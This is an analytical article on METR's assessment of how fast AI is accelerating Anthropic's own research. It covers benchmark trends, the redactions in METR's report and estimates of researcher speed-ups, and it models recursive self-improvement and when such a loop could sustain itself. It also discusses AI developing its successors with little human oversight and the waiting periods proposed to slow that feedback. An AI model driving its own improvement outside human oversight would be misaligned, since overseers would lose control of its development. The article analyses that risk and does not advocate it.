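The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They saw test scores for unreleased models, measures of progress in pretraining and reinforcement learning, and data on training compute, headcount and spending on AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 employees. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's own test results.

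METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any nonpublic information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. The company said this information could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the cuts make METR's work harder to check.

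METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that one METR team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capability and safety work.

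### The evidence from benchmark scores

The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which it had used for Claude Mythos Preview. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other choices, such as its assumption about the distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The benchmark scores alone are therefore consistent with anything from a slight acceleration to a near tripling. Even after considering the evidence it could not publish, METR would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

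Much of the case depends on models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three: Model 2, which finished training in July; Model 3, in August or September; and Model 4, in September or October. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer unreleased models.

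In spring, Mythos Preview stood well above Anthropic's old trend and the next model was back on it, so Mythos Preview looked like an outlier. Adding several later models to the fit made a lasting change of slope more plausible than a single jump. METR dated each unreleased model by the day most employees could use it, which avoids comparing internal models with public ones released weeks after they were finished.

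### Why the industry's line stayed straight

In early November Epoch AI's index was still rising by 14 points a year, as it had since the first reasoning models. One reason the rate held steady is that the index covers the whole industry. When METR included other developers' models in its own estimate, the estimated acceleration fell from 1.9 times to 1.4 times, as Lorica (2026) also reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

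METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. The first is that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may understate their ability. If Anthropic's score appeared to rise by 15 points a year before October 2025 and has risen by 28.5 a year since, the rate has increased by a factor of 1.9, but the factor is only 1.4 if the earlier rate was really about 20. The second is that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Their scores would then be a worse guide to ability, and including them could hide part of a real acceleration at Anthropic. METR's published evidence does not show which explanation is right.

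Epoch AI's line also reflects public models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that someone looking only at those models could reasonably see a jump at Mythos and no other change in the rate of progress, but that the newer internal models rule out this interpretation. If Anthropic keeps its best models internal for longer, the public line can stay straight while the company's own line bends upwards.

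The public scores cover too little time to rule out an acceleration. Claude Opus 4.6 was 1.7 points below Epoch AI's line in February, and Claude Fable 5 was close to it in June, so Anthropic gained about two points on the line in four months. If it had improved at 1.9 times the line's rate, it would have gained about four. That two-point difference is small compared with the errors in individual scores.

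Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, allows a slightly longer comparison. Epoch AI's line reaches about 167.5 on that date. If Anthropic's public models had improved at 1.9 times the line's rate since Fable 5, Fable 5.2 would score about 173. A score on the line would be evidence against an acceleration in the models Anthropic sells. It would be weaker evidence against an acceleration in the company's research because, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic was holding back some newer models until it had better safeguards against misuse.

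### Compute, hiring and help from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Training compute kept growing, but it would have had to grow faster to explain the acceleration.

Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, reports that David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind were among those who doubted METR's findings. They objected that the public report lacks rigor, largely because of the redactions, and that Anthropic's progress seems to be driven by compute spending that is growing even faster than capabilities. Anthropic's total compute spending did speed up, more than tripling between the first and third quarters of 2026. But much of that compute serves customers, and METR saw the figures for training.

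The objection still partly applies to the compute that researchers use for experiments and for running Claude as an assistant. METR treats experiment compute as separate from training compute, and its confident statement covers only training compute. If Anthropic gave its researchers many more chips, those chips may explain some of the speed-up that seems to come from AI.

METR's rough guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is twice as fast as before, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. METR calls this guess very uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagree about how much of the acceleration comes from AI. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more ideas.

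METR also thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode about recursive self-improvement, Rodriguez argues that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted. This argument is reasonable for a single burst but weaker for steady hiring or a series of breakthroughs. Most of the evidence METR used to weigh these explanations is secret.

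### How much faster the researchers would have to work

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why, if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

Effective compute depends on both software and physical compute. Researchers improve only the software, and growth in physical compute has not sped up. At the best-guess rates in the first section, effective compute grows by 1.7 orders of magnitude a year, one of which comes from software. To double that total to 3.4 while physical compute grows at the same rate, software would have to improve by 2.7 orders of magnitude a year, or 2.7 times as fast as before. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times.

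Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labor and experiment compute matter equally, so the speed of software progress is proportional to $\sqrt{L\,E}$, where $L$ is labor and $E$ is compute for experiments. With $E$ growing as before, making software progress 2.7 times as fast takes $2.7^2$, or about seven, times as much labor. She raises her estimate to about ten times, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

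The same formulas turn other estimates of AI's help into a pace of overall progress:

| Estimate of how much AI multiplies researchers' work | Multiplier | Implied pace of software progress | Implied pace of overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| *My picture of the present in AI*, spring 2026, engineering only | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Kwa, July 2026, lower bound | 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Anthropic staff using Claude Mythos 5 | about 6 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
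| Anthropic staff using the best internal model, October 2026 | about 12 | 3.5 | 2.4 |

The table doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find, so its last column is somewhat too high. The first row comes from *My picture of the present in AI*, which estimates the speed-up of engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic at 1.4 times at the start of 2026 and 1.6 times when it was written, shortly before Mythos Preview. Kwa (2026) used Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, he found that every standard economic model he tried implied a multiplier above two. He notes that others at METR disagree.

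METR's finding therefore fits the staff's own estimates much better than the outside ones. But the staff's figures come from informal Slack polls that people answered with emoji, and METR considers them very weak evidence. In May METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and its framing, and had cited its own research on how badly people judge such questions. Someone may also be 12 times as productive at a task that AI does well while the rest of the job takes as long as before.

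Cotra's multiplier of about ten matches the polls surprisingly well, but the match doesn't independently confirm METR's result. She worked backwards from a doubling of progress, so if the true figure is 1.4 instead of 2, the same formulas give a multiplier of only about 2.8.

### A one-time boost and a growing loop

In the cases so far, developers chose the inputs and capability followed. In the first section's notation, ability $y$ depended on an input $x(t)$ that companies could plan. When AI does part of the research, the growth of $x$ depends on $y$ as well:

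$$\frac{dy}{dt} = f'(x)\,\frac{dx}{dt}, \qquad \frac{dx}{dt} = g(t, y).$$

Here $g$ is the growth rate of effective compute, given the date and the ability of current AI. Steady spending no longer guarantees steady growth in effective compute, so a forecaster who accepts Christiano's argument about money can't infer smooth progress from steady budgets alone.

The feedback doesn't have to accelerate without limit. Suppose that total research effort doubled every year before AI helped, which is about what a threefold rise in research compute and a 1.6-fold rise in staff would give. Suppose also that AI makes software research 2.7 times as productive and never gets any more helpful. The overall pace of progress doubles at first. But each further doubling of effort then has to start from a larger total, so the pace falls to about 1.5 times the old one after six months and 1.3 times after a year.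 In the long run, the lab is about ten months ahead of its old trend and improves at the old rate again.

The faster pace can last only if AI keeps becoming more helpful. Anthropic's staff reported a boost in October twice as large as the one they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier, and METR thinks AI's contribution has grown over time. Both suggest that AI's help is growing, but neither shows that the process can sustain itself. The help could also be growing because people are still learning to use AI, in which case the growth would end once everyone had learned.

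To see when the process would sustain itself, let $Q$ be all research effort so far and $A$ the efficiency of the software. Assume that each doubling of $Q$ gives $r$ doublings of $A$, so $A$ is proportional to $Q^r$. Using the square-root formula for research effort,

$$\frac{dQ}{dt} \propto \sqrt{L\,E}.$$

If AI does all the research, twice as efficient software lets the lab run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so $L$ is proportional to $A$. With a fixed amount of compute for experiments, the growth rate of $Q$ is then

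$$\frac{1}{Q}\frac{dQ}{dt} \propto Q^{\,r/2-1}.$$

The growth rate rises over time if $r$ is above 2 and falls if $r$ is below 2, a threshold like the one in the nuclear pile. If research needed no compute for experiments, an $r$ above 1 would be enough for the growth rate to rise.

Davidson's best guess for $r$ was 1.25, between those two thresholds. On that guess, AI research would run away on a fixed stock of chips only if experiments mattered less than Cotra assumes. More recent estimates allow a higher value. If research effort doubles every year, software efficiency must improve more than fourfold a year for $r$ to exceed 2. Epoch AI's best guess, tenfold, implies an $r$ of 3.3, but the low end of its range, twofold, implies an $r$ of 1.

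Two simplifications affect the threshold in opposite directions. Better software also makes each AI researcher more capable, which lowers the threshold. But the threshold rises if extra labor is a poor substitute for experiments, as when a thousand researchers wait for the same chips. Even if $r$ is below 2, progress continues because the growing stock of chips provides more compute for experiments each year.

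### Does the evidence favor the loop?

METR found no sign of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It therefore sees a significant risk of even faster acceleration. But it says that its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment and that it isn't confident in its view.

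Cotra thinks a simple extrapolation, in which each speed-up brings the next one sooner, would lead to superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, within a year. Mowshowitz gives a similar timescale for AI that fully automates its own improvement, and thinks progress is already several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a forecast of rapid AI development. These extrapolations hold only if the doubling came from AI and $r$ is large enough to compound it. The public evidence that the doubling came from AI is uncertain, and there is almost none that $r$ is large enough.

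METR says its estimate might be too high because the index favors tasks that a computer can check, and because Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025, which would make the later pace look faster. It also says the estimate might be too low because there are signs that some growth rates had recently increased further, and because gains on the index have sometimes understated gains in real use. Anthropic's benchmarks are also nearing saturation, so the index may become less reliable.

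Anthropic's account has moved towards METR's. In its public risk report in August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. It thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a value above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

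Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic reaches the threshold when capabilities progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup. Cotra believes Anthropic has already crossed it. In the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the definition.

Whether the pace has doubled could depend on the baseline. METR compares the current pace with the average between March 2024 and October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. If that average includes an unusually slow stretch, the current pace could be twice the average but less than twice the fastest rate. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research, and he promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

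*Iron Makes Iron* argues against treating all use of AI in AI research as one dangerous process. People have long used AI to improve AI, and a technology can be an important input to its own production while people stay in charge. The paper calls it a bad idea to let AI develop its successors with little or no human oversight, but treats this as a narrower risk. The distinction also matters for forecasting, because while people still do an essential part of the research, their time limits how fast the loop runs, and the formula for AI that does everything doesn't yet apply.

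### When Claude can do the research alone

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does the work under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models rated the work, so errors in their judgment could affect the result.

A rise from 1% to 26% in six months can lead to very different forecasts. If the share keeps rising linearly, it will reach 50% in about February 2027 and 90% near the end of that year. If it follows a logistic curve, it will pass 50% in October 2026 and 90% around February 2027. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates to Claude leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and perhaps doing nearly all of it by the end of that year, which is close to the linear forecast.

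Even if Claude leads 26% of the work, that can't explain a doubling of progress. By the formula for bottleneck tasks in the previous section, people would get through research about 1.35 times as fast if they spent no time on the work Claude leads and moved to the rest. Under Cotra's square root, this would speed up overall progress by about 10%. So most of AI's effect must come from helping people with the work they still lead, which is also what Anthropic's staff told METR. They said that AI could not yet make very significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, but that there were "signs of life".

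By the same formula, the effect of independent work would grow rapidly near the end. After the final step, the amount of labor would depend on chips and software instead of the number of people a company can hire. A gradual rise in the share of work Claude leads could therefore produce a sharp rise in research output, much as in the replication table.

Judgment may be the last skill AI agents lack for research. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*). The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Repeating one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome. These agents would score high on an index of engineering skill, but their finished research was not good enough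 to use.

This small study covers two papers, and Anthropic has since trained stronger models. It still shows why the percentage of work that AI leads could overstate how close AI is to working alone. If experts have to check every result as carefully as their own, adding AI researchers lengthens the queue of unchecked claims. Much of the engineering skill that models already have would become useful at once if they learned to tell good results from bad ones.

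In *When AI builds itself*, published in June, Anthropic wrote that it had not developed AI that can design and develop its own successor without human help, and that such AI is not inevitable. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI still could not build its successor but might be able to "in the near future". He announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Work on safety and security is exempt. He also asked Congress to make every leading lab wait 60 to 90 days.

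A waiting period acts directly on the feedback by delaying when a new model starts helping to build the next one. Anthropic's three unreleased models finished training about a month or two apart. With a 14-day wait, researchers could still use each model for much of the time before its successor arrived, while a wait of 60 to 90 days would usually leave them working with a model at least one generation old. The blogger behind Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check whether it keeps the 14-day rule, and that the company decides which research counts as safety work. METR could look at much of Anthropic's internal data during an earlier assessment, but that ended a month before the rule took effect.
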